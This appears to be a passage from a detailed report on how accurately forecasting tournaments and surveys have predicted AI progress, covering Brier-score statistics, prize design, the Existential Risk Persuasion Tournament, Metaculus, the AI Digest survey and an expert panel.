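| 10 points | 20 points | 92% |
| 10 points | 30 points | 99% |

A forecaster who is typically off by 15 points beats one who is typically off by 10 in more than a fifth of contests. By a rough calculation, the better forecaster's chance of winning would fall from 78% to about 65% with 25 questions and rise to about 94% with 400. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites another simulation, in which a forecaster with random errors beat one who knew the true probabilities in 24% of 50-question contests.

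*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule for judging the gap between two people's Brier scores. If their forecasts typically differ by δ and they answer N independent questions, the standard deviation of the gap is at most δ/√N. With 100 questions and forecasts that typically differ by 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 would be strong evidence that one forecaster is better. To detect a gap half as large, organisers need four times as many questions.

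The gaps between scores in real contests are often smaller. The winner of one football prediction contest led by 0.002, and in two contests less than 0.01 separated first from third. Contestants' ranks were reliable only to within about three to five places either way.

### Why the winner is often not the best

Luck matters even more in a large field, because only one of many weaker forecasters has to be lucky to beat the best. In Aldous's simulation of 300 contestants, described earlier, this was enough to stop the very best from ever winning.

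He explains the result with 100 questions that are all as uncertain as a coin toss. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% each time has an expected score of 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster because the errors may happen to match the outcomes. If 100 people forecast this way, about 15 will finish ahead of the perfect forecaster.

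A small forecasting error often improves a forecaster's score by luck, whereas a mistake in sport usually hurts and only occasionally helps. When the true probability is 50%, a forecast of 60% improves the score about as often as it worsens it, and worsens it only slightly on average.

The paradox depends on the strongest contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, so that even the best were typically off by 10 or 15 points, better forecasters again had better chances of winning, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. This milder result probably applies better to AI tournaments, where nobody is likely to know the true probabilities closely. Because first place in one contest is weak evidence of skill, organisers who want to find good forecasters should look at a broad group of high finishers over several contests.

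### Why a hundred questions about AI may count as ten

The calculations above assume that surprises on different questions are unrelated. This is often false for questions about AI. One strong model can raise a dozen benchmark scores, as in the earlier example, and a shortage of chips could delay a whole list of product launches. A forecaster who expected fast progress would then be right or wrong on all of the affected questions together.

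Statisticians can estimate how many independent questions a related set is worth. If the gap between two forecasters' scores has the same correlation r for every pair of questions, the effective number is:

> Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 100 questions and a correlation r of only 0.1, the effective number of questions is about 9. The gap needed for strong evidence in the earlier example rises from 0.02 to about 0.07. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

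Shared biases among forecasters make this worse. Aldous also simulated a field in which half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half too low. If unusually many or few events happened, some of the biased contestants did better than the accurate ones. An AI tournament may have similar camps. After a year of surprisingly fast progress, the top of the leaderboard could be full of people who always expect fast progress, including some who expected far too much.

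Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated, so that a group of related questions doesn't decide a tournament. Organisers can also ask about topics with different causes, such as benchmark scores, regulation and company revenue, and run contests over several years. When they calculate margins of error, they should treat a group of linked questions as a unit. ForecastBench, for instance, asks for forecasts of the same dataset question at up to eight dates, and the results for those dates can't count as independent tests.

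### Prizes that reward exaggeration

A contestant who wants to win a prize for first place may misreport her beliefs even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 people answer one question and all believe the event is 70% likely. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning a prize drawn among them. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which gives her a 70% chance of the prize. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but the prize doesn't depend on it. If everyone else also reports 100%, her best move is to report a lower probability, which wins her the prize if the event doesn't happen.

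Even in real tournaments, where rivals don't all agree, contestants have an incentive to stand out. Sempere notes that prizes for the top few distort forecasts more when there are fewer questions. With many independent questions, a contestant who keeps exaggerating is less likely to win a prize. Questions about AI are often related, so a long list of them may reduce this distortion less than its length suggests.

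Organisers can reduce the problem by spreading out the prize money. Metaculus used to base prizes on the exponential of each person's total score, which could give nearly everything to one winner. Since March 2024, it has divided the money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* describes a contest with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. An excellent forecaster who gets +40 on every question has a total of 1,200, an equally good one who joins halfway has 600, and a decent one who always gets +10 has 300. They receive about $762, $190 and $48.

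Squaring scores still gives forecasters some reward for taking risks. If a forecaster with a total of 100 takes a gamble with equal chances of finishing on 0 or 200, her expected squared score doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. Metaculus describes the system as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. The safest alternative is to pay everyone a fixed amount for each point of a proper score, but organisers then spend much of their budget on mediocre forecasters.

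A lottery can offer a single prize without rewarding exaggeration. Aldous points to work by Jens Witkowski and colleagues on contests in which honesty is the best strategy. In one such design, each of n contestants has this chance of winning on a question:

> Chance of winning = (1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / n

The contestants' chances of winning the lottery always add up to 1, and none can be negative. A contestant can raise her chance only by lowering her expected Brier score, so she should report what she believes. But skill makes little difference in a single draw. With 100 contestants, a person who scores 0.10 when the others average 0.20 has a 1.1% chance of winning, compared with 1% for an average contestant. Organisers can instead hold a separate lottery for every question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This favours skill more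 strongly, but it encourages honest forecasts only if the questions are independent.

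## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show about experts and superforecasters?

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts spent several months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had known answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them. Experts did better on four prominent questions about AI, but both groups expected much slower progress than occurred.

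### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for funding in the summer of 2021. People who discussed existential risks often cited estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but those were one person's judgements. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the organisers wanted to know whether other experts would give similar numbers. They spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

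About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. Published accounts give the group sizes as 80 and 89 but differ on which group was larger.

Every participant forecast the chance that AI, nuclear war and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers also gave each person a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run, and participants could choose to answer more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study that draws on the forecasts, counts 59, probably because many questions covered several dates.

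The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

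The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for reasons that persuaded others. They could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to pay for them, so on distant questions they rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

### The debate changed few minds

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the hope behind this design was that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge on good forecasts. The groups didn't converge, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in 2023, reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%.

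Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability. Both groups could start from data on how often asteroids hit the Earth, but they had no similar data for AI.

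Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that four months of discussion should have changed the forecasts of people who were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants instead looked for support for what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. This explanation fits the finding that participants who were very worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other participants were.

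It is unknown whether the debate improved near-term forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had forecast the shorter-range questions at both the start and the end of the tournament to measure any convergence, which he called a flaw in the project. The accuracy results therefore describe people who had taken part in the debate but don't show how it affected their accuracy.

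### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which analyses the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Some had yes-or-no answers, while others asked for prices, benchmark scores or dates, so the institute expressed accuracy in standard deviations to put all the questions on a common scale.

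Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles.

The two groups could still differ in skill. Thirty-eight questions is a small number, and many of them concerned the same few technologies. If the gaps on different questions had a correlation of 0.1, the 38 questions would be equivalent to about eight independent ones, by the formula for related questions given earlier.

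The result is also consistent with the superforecasters' success in the IARPA tournament, where they could update their forecasts until each question closed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting stopped in October 2022, and some answers weren't known until more than two and a half years later.

Parity could mean that both groups forecast well or that both forecast badly, so the institute compared them with other benchmarks:

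| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Educated members of the public | 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant |
| Median of participants' forecasts | About 1 standard deviation better than individual participants |
| "No change" algorithm | Individuals failed to beat it; the median forecast may have done so |
| Trend extrapolation | Neither individuals nor the median forecast beat it |

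The gap between participants and the public is large, and the institute compares it to the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But participants had spent months reading and arguing about the subject, while the organisers had recruited members of the public online and asked them similar questions. The gap therefore reflects a difference in preparation as well as any difference in ability.

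Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. On these topics, asking many people would therefore have helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, "no change" and trend extrapolation. If a benchmark score had risen from 40% to 50% in the past year, "no change" would predict 50% for the next year and trend extrapolation would predict 60%. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

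The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Until a rare event happens, the lowest forecast scores best, so the algorithms' scores may overstate how well they forecast rare dangers. The comparison is fair for the slow-moving quantities, because anyone could easily have extended the trend. But it covers all 38 questions together, so it doesn't establish that extending trends would have predicted the AI results.

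### Four surprises about AI

Participants forecast how well language models would score on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The models scored much higher on all three than participants had expected. Participants also forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

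The institute reports the probabilities each group had given to these outcomes. The Brier scores in the table are illustrations, not the institute's results. Each outcome is counted as a yes-or-no event that happened, so a 9.3% forecast scores (0.093 − 1)² = 0.82.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
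| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| **Mean** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | **0.82** | **0.58** |

The mean absolute distance was 0.90 for superforecasters and 0.75 for experts. Experts did better on every question and on both measures. But they put less than 50% on each of the four outcomes, and answering 50% throughout would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

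These illustrative scores are unsuitable for ranking people. The benchmark questions were numerical, and any exact score would have had a tiny probability, so the percentages must refer to a range of results, presumably those at least as high as the real one. The threshold is then the real result itself, so the answer is always yes and higher probabilities always score better. Someone certain that AI would get perfect marks on every benchmark and win Olympiad gold in 2023 would have a Brier score of 0 on all four rows, despite being wrong each time. A score for the whole forecast, such as the CRPS or the quantile loss, would penalise that person for overestimating the results.

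The four outcomes are also too closely related to show who forecasts AI better. They all depended on progress in language models, and two of them, MATH and the Olympiad, test similar skills.

Experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did. For MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, the ratios were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get a combined ratio of about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour. But if one cause, faster progress in language models, produced all four surprises, the evidence is closer to that of a single question, with a ratio of between 2 and 4. The right ratio is probably somewhere between 65 and that lower range.

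Superforecasters also expected slower progress than experts did on longer-range questions. They expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, to arrive in 2060, compared with 2046 for experts. Superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and experts by 2038. Karger sees these forecasts as fairly close, unlike the groups' forecasts of AI's economic effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

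### Why experts' lead on AI didn't carry over

If experts did better on these AI questions but no better overall, they must have done worse on others. Climate technology is the clearest example. The figures below are for 2024, and the forecasts are group medians.

| Quantity | Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
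| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Superforecasters and experts were both far too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, but superforecasters were closer on both. Their forecast for the cost of hydrogen was off by $3, while the experts' was off by $4. Superforecasters predicted 32 times the actual amount of carbon capture, and experts predicted 60 times.

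Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. One explanation is that AI experts understood their subject better than climate experts understood theirs. Another is that people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but only the first would be a reason to trust AI experts more on future AI questions.

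Superforecasters' caution would also have suited the questions about unlikely events, where the best-scoring answer was close to zero, but it hurt their accuracy when AI changed quickly. The overall result depends on the mix of topics as well as the forecasters' skill. A tournament with more AI questions might have favoured experts, and one with more climate questions might have favoured superforecasters.

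The experts in the two fields were also mostly different people. Some groups were very small, and Karger mentions only about ten nuclear experts. So the parity between experts and superforecasters is an average over several small groups whose records may differ. It is weak evidence of how well an AI expert would forecast the price of hydrogen, or the reverse.

### Doubts about recruitment and effort

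The experts were volunteers, not a representative sample of their fields. Tetlock's team advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, and asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members consider existential risks a priority. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Two analysts reviewed applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled disagreements. They checked applicants' credentials but not whether their opinions were typical of their fields.

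Dropout may have made the sample even less typical. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that 51% of experts left the tournament, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The reader suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept arguments about extinction. Nobody has tested this, but if it's true, the difference between the groups' risk estimates partly reflects who was willing to spend months on the project.

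This problem is more serious for the extinction estimates than for the accuracy results, because a biased sample can misrepresent what experts think. The participants' forecasts of MMLU scores can be checked against the actual scores no matter who made them, but the results can't establish that AI researchers in general would have done as well.

Several participants also described losing motivation. One recalled working for about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for teammates' feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Teams had about a dozen members, most known only by usernames. Another participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and would have preferred calls. These are a few people's recollections, but low effort could help explain why individuals did no better than simple algorithms.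 It could also explain part of the gain from taking the median, which reduces the influence of careless answers.

However, more effort might not have produced more agreement. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. One side put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants largely understood one another's arguments by the end, but their estimates had barely moved. Even the most informative short-term question they considered would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap by 2030.

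The question format may also have affected the extinction estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format would have affected tournament participants less, since experts had already considered the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results dramatically.

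### The questions that resolve in 2030

Participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on economic measures that don't depend directly on benchmark scores, such as labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. These should test more broadly who understands AI's effects.

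One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A no would put superforecasters ahead by only 0.008 on the Brier score, while a yes would put experts ahead by 0.15, about nineteen times as much. Superforecasters could therefore score better on many such questions and still fall behind overall if one resolves yes.

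## How accurate were public tournaments and surveys on AI progress?

Forecasters in public tournaments and surveys have usually beaten naive baselines on questions about AI. They have often underestimated benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, but they have also overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and public concern about AI.

### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts "near chance"?

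In an analysis published in March 2023, Metaculus's community forecast had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Critics called this "near chance", since always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the figure covered only a small subset of its questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, for which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts, the community forecast scored 0.207.

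Metaculus also scored 88 numerical questions. It rescaled each question's range of possible answers to run from 0 to 1, so the CRPS is the average Brier score across all thresholds in the range.

| | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | Improvement on baseline | CRPS, numerical questions | Improvement on baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 | 17% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 27% | 0.103 | 40% |
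| Baseline | 0.25 | | 0.172 | |

The weighted forecast gives more influence to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme. The baseline forecast is 50% on yes-or-no questions and an even spread of probability over the range on numerical ones. An even spread is easy to beat because, for example, if a benchmark runs from 0% to 100% and the best system already scores 60%, anyone can rule out a best score below 60%. The larger improvement over the baseline on numerical questions is therefore only weak evidence that people forecast them better.

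Metaculus argued that a Brier score of 0.207 is respectable on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a worse score on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. Metaculus researchers also simulated scores on these 64 questions, assuming the community forecast was perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

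The simulation is good evidence against the claim that the forecasts were badly calibrated. But calibration is only part of the score, and a Brier score of 0.207 doesn't indicate much ability to tell which events would happen. If 29% of the questions had resolved as yes, someone who forecast 29% every time would have scored about the same. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Metaculus was also assessing its own product, as one reader pointed out when asking for the data and code.

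Extremising helped on the yes-or-no questions but not on the numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher explained in reply to readers that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong, and that extremising made this worse.

### Benchmarks too low, other measures too high

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) asked whether forecasters expected AI to advance too quickly or too slowly, a question neither side in that dispute asked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the tournament's questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. The tournament offered prize money, which might have encouraged more careful forecasts.

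For each question, Prieto calculated how much of the forecast's probability lay below the actual result. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of results should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. If many results fall near the top, the forecasts were too low. Prieto found no sign of bias across all 69 questions, but this was because errors in different categories cancelled out.

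| Category | Example | Direction of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of language or image recognition | Too low |
| Computing power | Chip performance per dollar | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a research field | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

These results may mean that AI was improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged. Prieto doubts that the other categories measured those effects well. Several computing questions used a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines lack the chips used to train AI. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very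 soon afterwards.

Accuracy was poor. Prieto used a logarithmic scale on which a forecast that spreads probability evenly scores zero, and higher scores are better. Forecasts in the tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than an even spread. The questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

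Larger crowds weren't more accurate. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and 25 may be enough for most of the benefit of averaging. Accuracy also didn't depend on how long questions took to resolve after forecasting closed. But Prieto compared waits of less than a year with waits of about two years, so this result isn't evidence that forecasts for 2040 are reliable.

When forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. Results fell below the forecast's 10% quantile more often than between its 10% and 50% quantiles. If the forecasts had been calibrated, results would have fallen between the 10% and 50% quantiles four times as often as below the 10% quantile.

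Metaculus had run a smaller series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. The group averaged 1.77 on the same logarithmic scale, much better than 0.70, and showed no bias in either direction. But that score comes from only 11 numerical questions, which may have been easier.

### What the AI Digest survey of 2025 found

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey with a simpler design, in which every forecast was for 31 December 2025. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), people could answer from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and could skip any question. After filtering the data, the organisers had 421 respondents.

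AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the aggregate was the median of everyone's median forecasts. The table compares this aggregate with the results that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported after the year ended. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Absolute distance | 80% ranges containing the result |
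|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 76.5% |
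| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; an expert solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 86.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 points too high | 73.0% |

The median forecast was off by an average of 10.1 percentage points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. A forecast of no change would have been off by an average of 34.4 points, even with the later starting value for FrontierMath. It would have been more accurate than the median forecast only on public concern, which rose much less than the median forecaster expected.

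The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Combining the two groups' forecasts produced a figure close to the actual score.

On SWE-bench Verified, many respondents expected scores to approach a ceiling of about 90%. The models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had collectively solved 87% of its problems, so a forecast of 88% meant that one system would solve more problems than all of those models combined.

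For the Cybench forecast, the organisers told respondents that the best existing score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would withhold high scores on hacking tests to avoid scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what AI could do.

Some of the results were also uncertain. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks, and untested leading models might have scored higher.

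### Why the revenue forecast was so far off

The revenue question asked for annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This is much higher than the year's total when a company is growing quickly. Some people may have forecast the year's total by mistake. But of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the year's total.

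An outdated starting value explains more of the error. The organisers' starting value of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the December figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting value and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in one year, which few people expected.

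Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reviewed her own answers on Planned Obsolescence. She had forecast $17 billion by multiplying the organisers' starting value by the growth she thought likely. Most of her benchmark forecasts were also too high. The one exception was FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement. She said this was the reverse of the usual pattern, in which people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's practical value.

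### How one settlement decision changes a Brier score

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 40% for persuasion. Epoch AI counts the first three increases as having happened. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category, so that question had no answer.

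The Brier scores for the three settled questions are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their mean is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. However, Binksmith and colleagues had written in May 2025 that they wouldn't be able to settle the weapons question, which scored 0.49, because OpenAI had changed how it measured those risks. Without that question, the mean is 0.14. Whether the crowd did slightly worse or clearly better than 50% forecasts therefore depends on the decision to count that question, which had nothing to do with how people forecast.

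### Ranges, rankings and who took part

Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, which is close to the target. The share varied from 57.7% on revenue to 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Each question had only one result, so a surprise could make many people's ranges miss at once, and these figures are weak evidence of any individual's calibration. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

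Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and higher was better. Neither Epoch AI nor the AI Futures Project gives the formula in its write-up. Group averages were close to zero, which suggests that the score compared respondents with one another. A bad forecaster could fall much further below zero than a good one could rise above it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which co-ran the survey, left himself off the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

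People who answered after the o3 announcement had an advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, ranked 41st out of 413 overall but 8th among the 138 who answered before the announcement. His colleague Jonas Vollmer ranked 10th overall and 8th among the 275 who answered after it.

Epoch AI used the scores to test whether people who expect transformative AI soon are better forecasters. It divided respondents by when they thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On the benchmark questions, those who said 2030 or earlier averaged −0.014, and those who gave a later date averaged 0.059. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

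The groups with shorter timelines did expect higher benchmark scores. But someone with a long timeline can still expect rapid gains on benchmarks if they think the scores are weak evidence of AI's ability to replace human workers. One year of scores can't settle whether they're right.

The sample also limits what the comparison can show. Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the consequences would be extremely bad. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, most had five years or less. The "long timelines" group therefore contained few people who expect AI to take a century, and the results don't represent AI researchers in general. Yet even this group, which expected fast progress, forecast only about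 half the actual revenue.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and added questions on how much AI speeds up work. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its year-end questions will not resolve until 31 December.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025, surveying the same people every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and it reweights the public's answers to match the US population.

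Each monthly set of questions, called a wave, has its own subject. The fourth, from November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. The tenth, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered subjects such as life expectancy. Many questions are about 2030 and 2040 as well as the near future, so most answers won't be known for years.

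Some questions depend on what the panel will think. In one early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030, and asked what share of panellists would choose each as closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first described this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the description after readers objected. The two differ because a person could be almost certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of panellists to think it has.

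The clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 forecast will be at least 19 points too low, and the score expected for 2030 came about five years early.

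A reader's comment on the institute's report noted that the set had 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, while an expert who forecast 14% was expecting about two.

The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the question counts the best score on any set, so differences in difficulty can raise the result but not lower it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a still higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which would make the miss 39 points instead of 19.

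The panel came closer on a question about METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a system completes successfully 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts of the longest such time by the end of 2026, made between 20 April and 11 May:

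| | Median forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |
| Best system when the survey began | 1.5 hours |
| Best system on 8 May 2026 | 3.1 hours |

Forecasters predicted a doubling in about eight months, and most of that increase happened before the survey had closed. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' median will be too if the figure rises by another 18 minutes before the end of the year. The groups can't yet be ranked by absolute distance, because their forecasts are close together and the final value is unknown.

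Superforecasters expected an AI system to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did.

Repeating questions also lets the institute see how people change their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked people to rank AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert's estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. The change is consistent with AI beating many forecasts that year, but it can't show whether the new estimates are more accurate.

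### Which way did the errors run?

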